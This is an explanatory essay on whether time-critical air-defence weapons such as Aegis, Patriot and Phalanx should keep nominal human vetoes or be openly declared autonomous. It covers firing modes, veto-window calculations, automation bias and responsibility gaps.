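# Human vetoes in name only and openly declared autonomy in time-critical weapons

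## How rapid-defence weapons work and what a human veto on them is

Rapid-defence weapons are automated guns and missile batteries that shoot down incoming missiles, aircraft, rockets and mortar rounds. Warships carry them, and armies place them around bases and cities. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Less than a minute can pass between first radar contact and impact, so computers do most of the work, and many of these weapons can find, select and fire at a target with no human action.

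Most rapid-defence weapons still let an operator approve or stop a shot. The dispute is about cases where this power is a *nominal veto*, meaning that it exists formally but the operator lacks the time, information or authority to use it well. One camp would drop the approval step in those cases and adopt *declared autonomy*, which means stating openly that the weapon selects and engages targets itself and naming in advance the people who answer for its conduct. The other camp would keep even a weak veto, arguing that it preserves some friction, deterrence and legitimacy in the use of force. Judging between them requires knowing what the operator of such a weapon actually does.

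### From radar contact to shot

Four American systems come up often in this debate: Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and C-RAM. All four follow roughly the same steps. A radar detects an object, and a computer opens a *track*, a running record of the object's position, speed and course. The object is then classified by what it is and whose it is, using evidence that includes its movement, its electronic emissions and its reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers with a code. The system then ranks the threats, assigns a weapon, fires, and checks whether the target is gone. The systems differ in which of these steps a person controls.

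Aegis is the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. *AEGIS Weapon System* (U.S. Navy, 2021) describes it as a total weapon system, "from detection to kill", built around a radar that searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time and can follow more than 100 targets. In its most manual form, an operator looks at each track and labels it friend, unknown or hostile. For more automation, the crew uses *doctrine statements*, pre-set rules that tell the system which tracks to identify or engage and with how much human action. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists five kinds. Three manage tracks. One sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries to everything in a given area, one labels tracks by location, speed, course and IFF reply, and one clears false tracks, such as weather, off the screen. The other two control weapons. Under Auto-SM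 (SM for Standard Missile), the system picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew, and a human fires. Under Auto-Special, the system fires by itself at any track that meets the set parameters, unless a human halts the engagement.

The commander chooses which statements to activate and how broadly to define them. A captain far out at sea with no civil traffic nearby might accept an Auto-Special statement covering every fast, low, closing track. The same captain in a strait beneath an airline route might limit it to one sector or leave it off. So a human does exercise judgment over an Auto-Special shot, but does so when the crew writes and activates the rule, perhaps hours before anyone knows which tracks will meet it.

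Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, has a similar set of modes. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two engagement modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it, and the operator can also abort the missile in flight. The engineers took the automatic mode's more or less all-or-nothing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. By Hawley's account, it has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can steer the engagement short of stopping it. He still accepts that ballistic missiles require the automatic mode, because those engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to take part in directly.

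Patriot has manual and automatic settings for identification, separate from its firing mode. A crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement, so that the operator approves a shot at a track the computer has already labelled hostile. Approving the launch does not confirm the label unless the operator also checks it, which takes time and other sources of information.

On paper, then, the two systems offer nearly the same choices, but Kahn and colleagues use them to show how far practice can diverge. A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy, by contrast, staffs an Aegis air engagement with several qualified sailors who can identify tracks by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. We can therefore learn from a list of modes what a human could do, but much less about what a human in a given unit will do.

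Phalanx is a ship's last line of defence, a 20 mm Gatling gun guided by its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode, it searches for targets, evaluates them, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed them on its own, though the operator can disengage a target with a manual override. In manual mode, it identifies a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which produces the gun, advertises Phalanx in *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024) as the only deployed weapon of its class "capable of completely autonomous" operation from search to kill assessment. The word "only" is a sales claim, but the rest of the description agrees with the Navy's training material.

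C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) puts the same gun on land. It grew out of a 2004 request by the US Army's chief of staff for something to protect troops in Iraq. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, two kinds of counter-fire radar detect the incoming round and work out where it came from, strobe lights warn people to take cover, and the network then authorizes the gun to fire explosive bullets. A crew can require human approval at that last step. Whether that approval is a meaningful check depends on how much time remains before the round lands.

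### What happens if nobody acts

Under *control by consent*, the weapon fires only if the operator approves, while under *control by exception*, it fires unless the operator stops it. Much of the literature instead uses the terms humans "in the loop" and "on the loop", but these obscure what the weapon does while the operator is still thinking, which matters most when time is short.

If the operator never reaches a decision, the weapon holds fire under consent and fires under exception. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *L* the loss if a hostile gets through, and *C* the loss if the weapon destroys a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Assuming the interceptor always hits, the expected loss is *pL* under consent and (1 − *p*)*C* under exception. Firing by default therefore has the lower expected loss only when *p* is greater than *C*/(*L* + *C*). If the two losses are equal,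 this threshold is 50 percent. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as letting a hostile through, the threshold rises to about 91 percent.

Hawley makes a similar complaint about Patriot in less formal terms. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where risk tolerance was very high. Patriot works in lower, cluttered airspace, where misidentification is far more likely. The default that suited Safeguard was therefore a poor fit for Patriot, at least against aircraft, though it can be a good fit against a confirmed ballistic missile.

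The default also affects what anyone can learn afterwards. When a weapon under exception fires without intervention, the operator may have agreed with the shot, missed the alert, or still been reading the screen, and the log looks the same in all three cases. Under consent, somebody must press something before the weapon fires, but the log of that press doesn't show whether the person had formed a view about the shot.

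Cowen and Williams (2021), two specialists in human-machine systems, take a position between the camps in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* They prefer "management by consent" because it keeps the operator engaged and so less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. But they make an exception when the time available approaches zero. This exception is sensible, but it leaves the hard cases open because the weapons in dispute operate near that limit.

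Consent and exception have fixed places on an older scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) apply a later version of it to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. The part that matters here is the middle:

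- Level 4: the computer suggests one action.
- Level 5: it carries out that action if the operator approves.
- Level 6: it allows the operator a restricted time to veto before it acts.
- Level 7: it acts, then necessarily informs the operator.

The published descriptions of the firing modes fit the scale roughly as follows.

| Mode | Operator's part | If the operator does nothing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
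| Aegis, Auto-SM | Fires after an alert | No shot | 4–5 |
| Phalanx, manual | Fires after a recommendation | No shot | 4–5 |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Authorizes the engagement | No shot | 5 |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | May halt the engagement | Shot | 6 |
| Patriot, automatic | May halt it, or abort the missile in flight | Shot | 6 |
| Phalanx, automatic | May override | Shot | 6 |

The 6s in the last column overstate the operator's control. Level 6 requires some time for a veto before the weapon acts. A system that fires as soon as a track meets its criteria allows none, so it belongs at level 7 even if the console has an abort button. So does a system that allows too little time for a person to use. Much of the dispute over nominal vetoes is about weapons documented as level 6 that work as level 7 in combat.

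### How long the veto window lasts

The *veto window* is the time between the system's announcement of an engagement and the last moment a human can usefully stop it. The following illustrative calculation uses round numbers that do not describe any particular ship.

Take a radar 20 metres above the sea and an anti-ship missile flying at 5 metres. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it comes within about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 27.6 km. (The heights are in metres, and the factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the air.) Suppose the ship wants to destroy the missile no closer than 5 km out. The missile then covers 22.6 km between appearing and being hit. Two things use up part of that time: 8 seconds for the system to form and classify the track, and 5.6 seconds for the interceptor to fly out to the meeting point. The rest is the window:

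window = 22.6 km ÷ missile speed − 8 s − 5.6 s

| Missile speed | Time to cover 22.6 km | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just under the speed of sound) | 75 s | about 62 s |
| 900 m/s (well over twice the speed of sound) | 25 s | about 12 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window by a factor of more than five, because the 13.6 seconds of machine time stay the same. At around 1,660 m/s, no time is left. If the track takes 16 seconds to classify instead of 8, the slow missile leaves 54 seconds, but the fast one leaves less than 4. If classification takes 8 seconds but four fast missiles arrive together, one person who must look at each has about 3 seconds per missile.

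Even these figures are overestimates of the time an operator has, because they are based on the weapon launching at the last useful moment and the ship making only one attempt. A crew that wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one earlier. A system in Auto-Special may launch as soon as the track qualifies, which leaves the operator only the interceptor's flight time in which to abort, if the weapon allows an abort.

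An officer who has a minute to decide can look at the track's history, ask a colleague about it and perhaps try a radio warning. In 12 seconds, the officer can notice the alert, find the track on the display, and accept or reject the computer's label for it, but has hardly any time to obtain information that the computer does not already have.

Guns leave even less time. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, describes close-in weapons as the final protection when a threat is "seconds from impact", created to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. If such a gun opened fire at 2 km (again an assumed figure), the slow missile would be under 7 seconds from the ship and the fast one just over 2. The Phalanx gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, so an operator who took one second to react to a mistaken engagement would stop it after 50 or 75 rounds.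 The crew can still block the gun from firing beforehand, for example when a friendly helicopter is due. That is a real decision, but the crew makes it before any particular target exists, and it applies to a period of time or a sector of sky.

Mortar rounds leave an intermediate amount of time. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 45 degrees to land 2 km away stays up for about 20 seconds, and detection, classification and the flight of the defending gun's bullets use part of that. The useful human check is also different. Few other things in the sky move like a mortar round, so the human mainly needs to check whether a friendly aircraft is crossing the line of fire.

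### Three questions about one switch

People who argue about "human control" of these weapons are often answering different questions: whether a stop control exists, whether the operator would use it to stop some wrong shots without stopping too many right ones, and who is accountable for the result.

A yes to the first question settles very little. Hawley writes that American air defence units have long worked under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and that officials have treated little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting it. Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defence systems and favour a new treaty on autonomous weapons, reach a similar view from the opposite political direction. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the targeting system reaches its decisions and where it is weak, have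 an adequate picture of the situation, and can question the machine's choice instead of trusting it. The ability to abort adds to these conditions but cannot replace them. Time is only part of this, because an operator who has a full minute but sees only the word "hostile" on the screen is not much better placed than one with 12 seconds.

The other two answers do not determine who is responsible either. Cowen and Williams hold that warfighters and commanders remain responsible for the actions of the automated weapons they employ, wherever the human is relative to the loop. On that view, a commander is responsible for an Auto-Special shot even if no one on watch could have stopped it. An institution using the same hardware could instead blame the operator who failed to press a button within the 12 seconds.

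The two camps are not exact opposites, because a weapon can be declared autonomous and keep its abort switch. The maker of the Phalanx gun advertises it as completely autonomous, yet its operator has an override. US policy has a category for such systems, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets themselves while an operator can intervene and halt them. Someone who favours declared autonomy can want the switch for a malfunction, a sudden ceasefire or a friendly aircraft off its route, and still deny that the operator approved each shot.

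Crews can also combine the two forms of control. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot commanders who wanted a second look left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a consent step to an exception mode, but the step worked as consent only if the people involved remembered which mode the system was in.

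The remaining disagreement is narrower but still serious. It is about whether the weapon should fire or hold fire when the operator has not decided, how much training and how many seconds of a short engagement should go towards giving the operator a chance to correct the weapon, and whether the operator should bear any of the blame when no correction comes.

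## The argument for declaring the weapon autonomous and naming who is responsible

The case for declared autonomy starts from the short veto window and ends with a claim about who should answer for a wrong shot. Its steps are:

1. In the fastest engagements, the operator cannot judge the shot in the time available.
2. People are responsible only for what they had some real control over.
3. So a nominal veto puts blame on the wrong person. It also hides the decisions that settled the outcome, and it costs time.
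4. Responsibility belongs to the people who made those earlier decisions, and the institution should name them before it uses the weapon.

Several writers supplied parts of this argument over about 25 years, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### A supervisor with only a veto

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, gave an early version of the first premise in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He predicted that weapons would become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct, leaving people to supervise and step in when the system malfunctions. He warned that the new technologies were leading somewhere "we may not want to go" but probably could not avoid. The political scientist P. W. Singer later quoted Adams in a passage that the blog The Dish reprinted in *The Robots Are Coming* (2009).

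Singer's *In the Loop*, an article for the Brookings Institution, discusses two cases in which the machine's judgment prevailed over the crew's. The humans "in the loop" had only a veto, and they were unwilling to use it against a computer they thought quicker and better than themselves. A longer veto window would help with the shortage of time that Adams describes, but it might not make crews more willing to overrule the computer.

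The premise that the human veto is nominal holds only in some engagements. The veto window shrinks from about a minute against slower missiles to about 12 seconds against faster ones, so the same weapon can have a nominal veto in one engagement and a usable one in the next. A navy that took the argument seriously would declare a particular mode autonomous against a particular class of threat, rather than the whole weapon.

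Someone who accepts the premise could also reasonably conclude that the military should restrict the weapon instead of declaring it autonomous. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that automation bias and short decision windows turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". The group also says that targeting algorithms can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions, and that adversaries will exploit an opponent's reliance on them.

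### Too little responsibility before the shot, too much after it

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, uses the term *moral buffer* for the psychological distance that an interface puts between people and the harm they cause. Part of her evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which an experimenter told subjects to give another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 percent refused when the person was remote. A weapons console also gives a recommendation that looks authoritative, so operators may leave responsibility to the computer, much as members of a group leave work to one another.

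Cummings favours keeping people engaged in the decision rather than removing the operator, even if that is somewhat less efficient. Her concept also poses a problem for declared autonomy, because a captain who activates a firing rule hours in advance is further from the people in the aircraft than the sailor at the console. Supporters have to hope that naming the captain as responsible for the rule makes up for this distance.

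In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that after an accident, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. American headlines focused on the pilots, and the articles mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

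Aviation rules encourage this allocation of blame. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators treat the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is officially considered to have failed. An investigator could similarly blame the operator of a weapon with a documented veto window for not using the 12 seconds the system allowed.

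Elish's cases come from nuclear power, aviation and cars, so extending the idea to air defence is an inference. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and inquiries had already established it when the press took up the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. A missile that destroys an airliner fits that description well, and there is usually an operator at the console who could be blamed.

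Together, the two concepts describe an operator who checks less because the machine seems to be in charge, but whom the institution later treats as the person who decided. This is unfair to the operator, but an institution could correct that by not blaming operators who had no time, without changing how the weapon fires. Supporters of declared autonomy therefore need a further reason to think that the approval step itself does harm.

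### Pretend human control

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, gives one argument for declaring the weapon autonomous in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022). She worries that "pretend human control" provides the appearance of safety and oversight and distracts people from other ways of achieving them. She argues that the control can be an illusion even when the operator has enough time.

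Her reason comes from how weapons are tested. Developers test a weapon together with its trained operators, and when the combination performs badly, they change something, often the display or the training. Davidovic imagines a system that identifies targets better than people do, but test staff keep distrusting it when a target is next to something that only looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading information, and the staff then correctly accept the system's label. After enough of these changes, developers have tuned the interface until operators comply.

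Nobody in this story acts in bad faith, and each change improves the test results. Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose a system recommends firing at 1,000 tracks, 990 hostile and 10 friendly. With the original display, operators wrongly reject 50 hostile tracks but catch 6 of the friendly ones. After the developers remove the cue behind most of the wrong rejections, operators reject only 5 hostile tracks but catch only 1 friendly track.

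| Arrangement | Hostiles let through | Friendlies shot | Total errors | Cost if a friendly counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 50 | 4 | 54 | 90 |
| Retuned display | 5 | 9 | 14 | 95 |
| No operator | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A team that counts every error equally will prefer the retuned display, and might then notice that removing the operator reduces errors further. But if the team treats a friendly loss as ten times as bad as other errors, it should keep the original display, because an operator using the retuned one has the same formal veto but stops only one wrong shot in ten.

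Davidovic holds that if a system works at least as well without a human, there may be no moral reason to keep one. The table also complicates this test, because nobody can apply it here until someone decides how many missed missiles are as bad as shooting down one airliner. That is one of the earlier decisions that an approval step can hide, and a supporter of declared autonomy should want whoever makes it to be named.

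Davidovic's other main argument is that it makes no moral difference whether a person picks out one target or describes a class of targets in advance, provided that the data are equally good. Her example of judgment exercised early is the Aegis commander's choice of doctrine statements. The proviso matters because an operator watching a live track may know something that the rule's author did not anticipate, such as an airliner's change of route. The two decisions are equivalent only when the operator has no time to use the extra information, so this argument depends on the first premise and can't independently support it. Davidovic's conclusion is also more open than the slogan suggests, since she allows that it is sometimes right not to use AI at all.

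### Make the review real or admit the autonomy

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the military can make the human's role genuine by slowing the system or narrowing its scope until review is possible. Otherwise, the essay argues, the military should acknowledge that the decision is effectively autonomous and design the controls and accountability to match.

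This choice arises because a reviewer who doesn't redo the machine's work loses much of their value, while redoing it removes much of the benefit of using the machine. The essay compares this to a Microsoft programme that ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, and American "digital escorts" formally entered their changes to satisfy Pentagon restrictions. The escorts often did not understand the code they were entering, and they met the requirement for an American in the loop without checking the changes.

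The dilemma is weaker than it looks, as the essay partly concedes. A reviewer who can't verify the machine's reasoning can still notice an absurd target. In air defence, that limited check may be the useful one. An officer who knows that a friendly helicopter is due back can stop a shot at it without reproducing the radar's classification.

The essay also argues that a rubber stamp is worse than useless because it adds delay without adding safety. This objection applies to approval steps but hardly at all to abort switches. Under control by consent, the weapon waits for approval, and a missile at 900 metres per second travels 4.5 km while an operator spends 5 seconds pressing "approve". Under control by exception, the weapon fires by default and need not wait, so an abort switch adds almost no delay unless the designers build in a pause for it.

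*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, argues that refusing to use AI also harms people, and that a commander who knowingly keeps a slower or less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm in order to feel innocent. This is right if the machine is in fact more discriminating, which someone has to demonstrate. The Cipher Brief essay, which deals mainly with cyber defence and targeting, concedes that militaries lack such evidence for most of the autonomous capabilities they are fielding or considering. If they declared these capabilities autonomous, they would therefore have to test them much more than they do now.

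If a military admits that a weapon is autonomous, the essay would hold accountable the people "upstream", meaning the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do. There is a serious objection to this approach in the philosophical literature.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. As John Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, people normally trace a machine's error back to its designers or owners, because they control how it operates. Machines that learn from experience weaken that link. Matthias argued that society must therefore either accept machines that do things for which nobody is responsible or give up their benefits.

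*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war, using the example of an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers who are clearly surrendering. The designers did not choose the attack, the commander could not predict it, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer is pointless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the killing.

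Some lawyers doubt that the accountability gap is unique to machines. Kevin Jon Heller points out that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime either, so a gap created by autonomous weapons should worry people only if it is larger than the existing one. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, agrees that the existing gap is real but argues that no one should accept it as inevitable.

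It is also unclear how far the responsibility gap applies to the weapons in this dispute. Sparrow's robots form their own beliefs and can depart from their programming, whereas a weapon under an Auto-Special statement fires at tracks that meet parameters a crew entered. If the parameters were too broad, the people who chose them made a decision that others can examine and criticise. Rapid defence still leaves a smaller problem of errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and this problem will grow if militaries hand classification to systems that learn their own criteria.

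### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose closing the responsibility gap by having a person of sufficiently high rank publicly agree, before deployment, to accept responsibility for whatever the autonomous weapons do. They call this a "blank check". The signer takes the praise as well as the blame, and needs no causal link to a particular act beyond the agreement itself.

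Consent separates this arrangement from scapegoating. The signer must be informed and willing, and anyone who forces the signature becomes responsible instead. Champagne and Tonkens compare the signer to a ship's captain, whose job includes answering for the officers aboard. They expect signers to insist on well-behaved weapons because the signers would bear the punishment. If nobody will sign, the military should not deploy the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and claim only that Sparrow overlooked this option.

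Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people cannot fairly take the blame for what they could not foresee, because blame implies fault. A commander who took every reasonable precaution is like a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of the driver's own, an example Kiener takes from Bernard Williams. Announcing in advance "I accept the blame" does not create a fault, just as declaring oneself hateful does not make hatred fitting. If the commander was at fault, for example by activating a reckless rule, then blame is appropriate whether or not the commander agreed to accept it. An advance agreement to take the blame is therefore either ineffective or redundant.

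The signature may make the commander liable to punishment without blame, as in criminal offences of strict liability, which require no proof of fault. Kiener replies that these are mostly minor regulatory offences with little stigma, whereas the offence here would be the killing of innocent people. The commander's consent justifies punishment less than it seems to, because it is given once, on taking the post, without knowing what harm will follow. Letting commanders decide case by case would be fairer to them, but they could then decline, leaving no one responsible.

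Kiener's objection succeeds against a truly blank cheque but is weaker when the officer signs for specific duties, because a signature can change what counts as fault. If a named officer has accepted the duty to check the test results and approve the firing parameters, failing to do so is that officer's fault, whereas without the assignment it might have been nobody's. A signature also removes some excuses. Suppose the officer knows the weapon misidentifies one target in 1,000 and expects 200 independent engagements. The chance of at least one misidentification is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. The officer can't foresee which aircraft the weapon will hit by mistake, but can foresee that it may well hit one, and so can't later claim to be surprised when it does.

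Taking that risk may still have been justified. If it was, and the weapon kills someone anyway, no one can properly be blamed. For such cases, Kiener proposes *answerability*, an obligation to give those with standing to ask an explanation of what happened. It can bring further duties to apologise, follow up on the people harmed and prevent a recurrence. People involved in developing or using the system can take on this obligation before or after the harm, much as someone creates a new obligation by making a promise. This seems to be the most that accepting responsibility in advance can achieve when no one is at fault. Relatives who want to see somebody punished may find it inadequate, but punishing a blameless officer would repeat the wrong that Elish describes, at a higher rank.

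### Responsibility that reaches nobody

A nominal veto at least identifies one person, the operator, as responsible. If responsibility is spread over designers, testers, commanders and the people who write the rules of engagement, each can blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands". In one of her examples, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

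Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. Schulzke holds commanders responsible, for example, for sending a weapon into combat with badly formulated rules of engagement and for neglecting foreseeable dangers. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On both views, people remain responsible even when they share that responsibility with others.

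That is plausible as philosophy, but an inquiry may still not find the right people. Cummings's discussion of "social loafing" gives a reason to worry, since people feel less responsible for a task they do as a group. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, treats every person and decision leading to a use of force as a point where accountability can apply or fail. Having more of these points helps only if someone is assigned to each.

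The named person must also understand the system well enough to answer for it. The "tracing condition" in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* requires that at least one person involved in designing or deploying a system understand both what it can do and why others may hold that person morally responsible for its effects. The paper doubts that military commanders currently meet either requirement. On an Aegis ship, the relevant knowledge is divided between software engineers, who know how the classifier fails, and the captain, who knows which airline routes cross the strait. If one person at the top signed for both, that person would be responsible in name only. The better version of the proposal names someone responsible for each decision and makes one senior officer answer for whether the decisions fit together.

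*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Smith, 2022) describes a case that even this does not settle, in which everyone takes reasonable care and the weapon still makes an unlawful attack. In that case, nobody may be culpable. Keeping a powerless operator at the console would not make that person guilty, though it would give others someone to accuse.

### The last person with a reason to object

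Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who defend the human in the loop often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983, Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he correctly believed that the computerised warning was false. A military that declares a weapon autonomous may remove the person in that position.

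Supporters reply that the operator can keep the abort switch and still object, though nobody may treat the operator's silence as approval. They add that people can object earlier. Champagne and Tonkens would let frontline soldiers formally record that they are unwilling to use the weapon, and a captain can refuse to activate a firing rule.

The captain can object in advance to a kind of shot, but only someone watching the screen can object to a particular one. How useful that later objection is depends on the veto window. Petrov was judging a warning of missiles whose flight would have taken about half an hour, which gave him time to doubt it. An operator with 3 seconds per missile has very little chance to do the same.

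The harder problem is that operators may watch less carefully if declaring the weapon autonomous means the shot is no longer their responsibility, and the abort switch would then be less useful. Cummings cites a flight-simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to justify their performance showed less automation bias and did better overall. Supporters of declared autonomy can limit the problem by keeping the operator answerable for a narrower task, such as stopping an obvious malfunction or a shot at a known friendly when there is time to act. The operator then has a reason to keep watching, and a fair defence if there was no time to act.

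## The argument for keeping even a weak veto

An operator who has 3 seconds per missile will rarely correct the weapon. People who would keep that operator's veto anyway give four reasons: friction, deterrence, legitimacy and precedent. Each could fail without affecting the others. For example, a navy might find that its operators catch no wrong shots and still want them at the console because the public expects a person there.

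### Friction

Under control by consent, someone has to act before each shot. This limits the number of shots to what the trained people on watch can approve, and it gives each of them a chance to notice something wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain that even a hurried look might help because machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Testers have fooled image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a person would hardly ever do. A human who is worse than the machine on average could therefore still catch some of its worst errors.

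This only works if the human sees something other than the computer's label for the track. Bode and Watts quote the maker of Crotale, a French short-range missile system, on why adding an infrared camera helps. Radar shows that something is flying, while the camera lets the operator see whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

Friction can also limit the damage after a first mistake. Suppose a crew has loaded the wrong identification codes, and 12 friendly aircraft are returning at ten-second intervals. The weapon, in automatic mode, fires at each one as it comes into range. If the operator takes 25 seconds to understand what is happening and stop the weapon, it has fired at three aircraft and the other nine get home. The veto is well worth having even though it comes too late for the first aircraft. It helps because all the errors have the same cause. If the wrong shots had unrelated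 causes and came months apart, stopping the weapon after one would not prevent the next. Under consent, the operator could end the firing by withholding approval, without having to find the stop control.

Supporters of declared autonomy can accept most of this, since they can keep the stop switch. The runaway series is a stronger argument for the switch, and for having someone watch the screen, than for approving every shot. Designers could also add friction without delaying the first shot. Bode and Watts credit the researcher Maya Brehm with asking how long a system may run, and how many targets it may engage, before the next human intervention. The weapon could, for example, pause after two engagements until a person renews its permission to fire. That pause could be fatal in a mass attack, so the commander would have to set the limit according to the threat.

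Requiring approval slows correct shots as well as wrong ones. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, new rules required specific authorization from the Air Force's controlling authority before an engagement. Ballistic missiles leave too little time for that, and Bode and Watts cite Hawley's judgment that the decision to require it "took Patriot out of the fight".

### Deterrence and escalation

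A human step might signal to an adversary that a state does not mean to shoot at everything that comes near. After an incident, it might also leave time for a call between headquarters before the next shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that human control protects against "runaway interactions", in which autonomous weapons on two sides respond to each other faster than anyone can follow and start an unintended war.

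But they make an exception for certain defensive weapons, because humans can't react fast enough. That exception covers most of the weapons in this dispute. Destroying a missile in flight also seems unlikely to provoke the side that fired it much further. Shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake carries a greater risk of escalation, but the operator may have more time in that case, because radar can usually detect a high-flying aircraft from much further away than a sea-skimming missile.

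Delay can also weaken deterrence. If the veto window is 12 seconds and each approval takes 3, one operator can approve four shots. An attacker who knows this can send five missiles, and a weapon that requires consent will not fire at the fifth. Patriot can reportedly guide up to nine missiles at once, so here the operator would limit the defence well before the equipment did. A second operator would raise the limit to eight. Letting one press approve a whole group would remove the limit, but the press would no longer be evidence that anyone had looked at a particular track.

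Supporters of the veto can answer that crews should require approval in quiet periods and switch to automatic mode when a large attack begins. This is sensible, but it makes restraint harder to signal. An adversary can't see who pressed a button inside a ship, so it has to rely on what the state says about its procedures. The state can get credit for restraint only by announcing its approval step, which also reveals the delay. Wargames are a better way than argument to test how adversaries interpret such announcements.

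### Legitimacy

Many people think that a person should stand behind each use of force, whether or not that person improves the outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini take one version of this view from Sparrow, the philosopher who applied the responsibility gap to war. Sparrow argues that even enemies owe each other recognition as persons, and that this relationship is missing when a machine launches the attack, because no one has decided whether the target should live or die.

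The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a machine following its targeting algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this reduces a decision about whether to take a life to a check that the target is lawful. The comparison is also weak because, unlike a lion, a weapon is built and activated by people, who can treat its victims with disrespect even if the weapon cannot.

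The dignity argument has little force in missile defence, though, because nobody is aboard an anti-ship missile. It matters when the supposed missile is really an airliner, but a weak veto does not satisfy it even then. The operator who lets the shot go ahead believes that the track is a missile, and so does not consider the passengers. To respect them, the operator would have to know that they were there, and a veto is often weak because the operator lacks that kind of information.

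Public conscience is separate from dignity. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called weapons that could target and attack human beings by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". If enough people feel that way, a state that drops the human step could lose allies or public support even if its weapons then made fewer mistakes. Surveys can measure how widespread the feeling is. However, Guterres was talking about weapons that attack people, and his words do not easily extend to a gun that shoots down mortar rounds.

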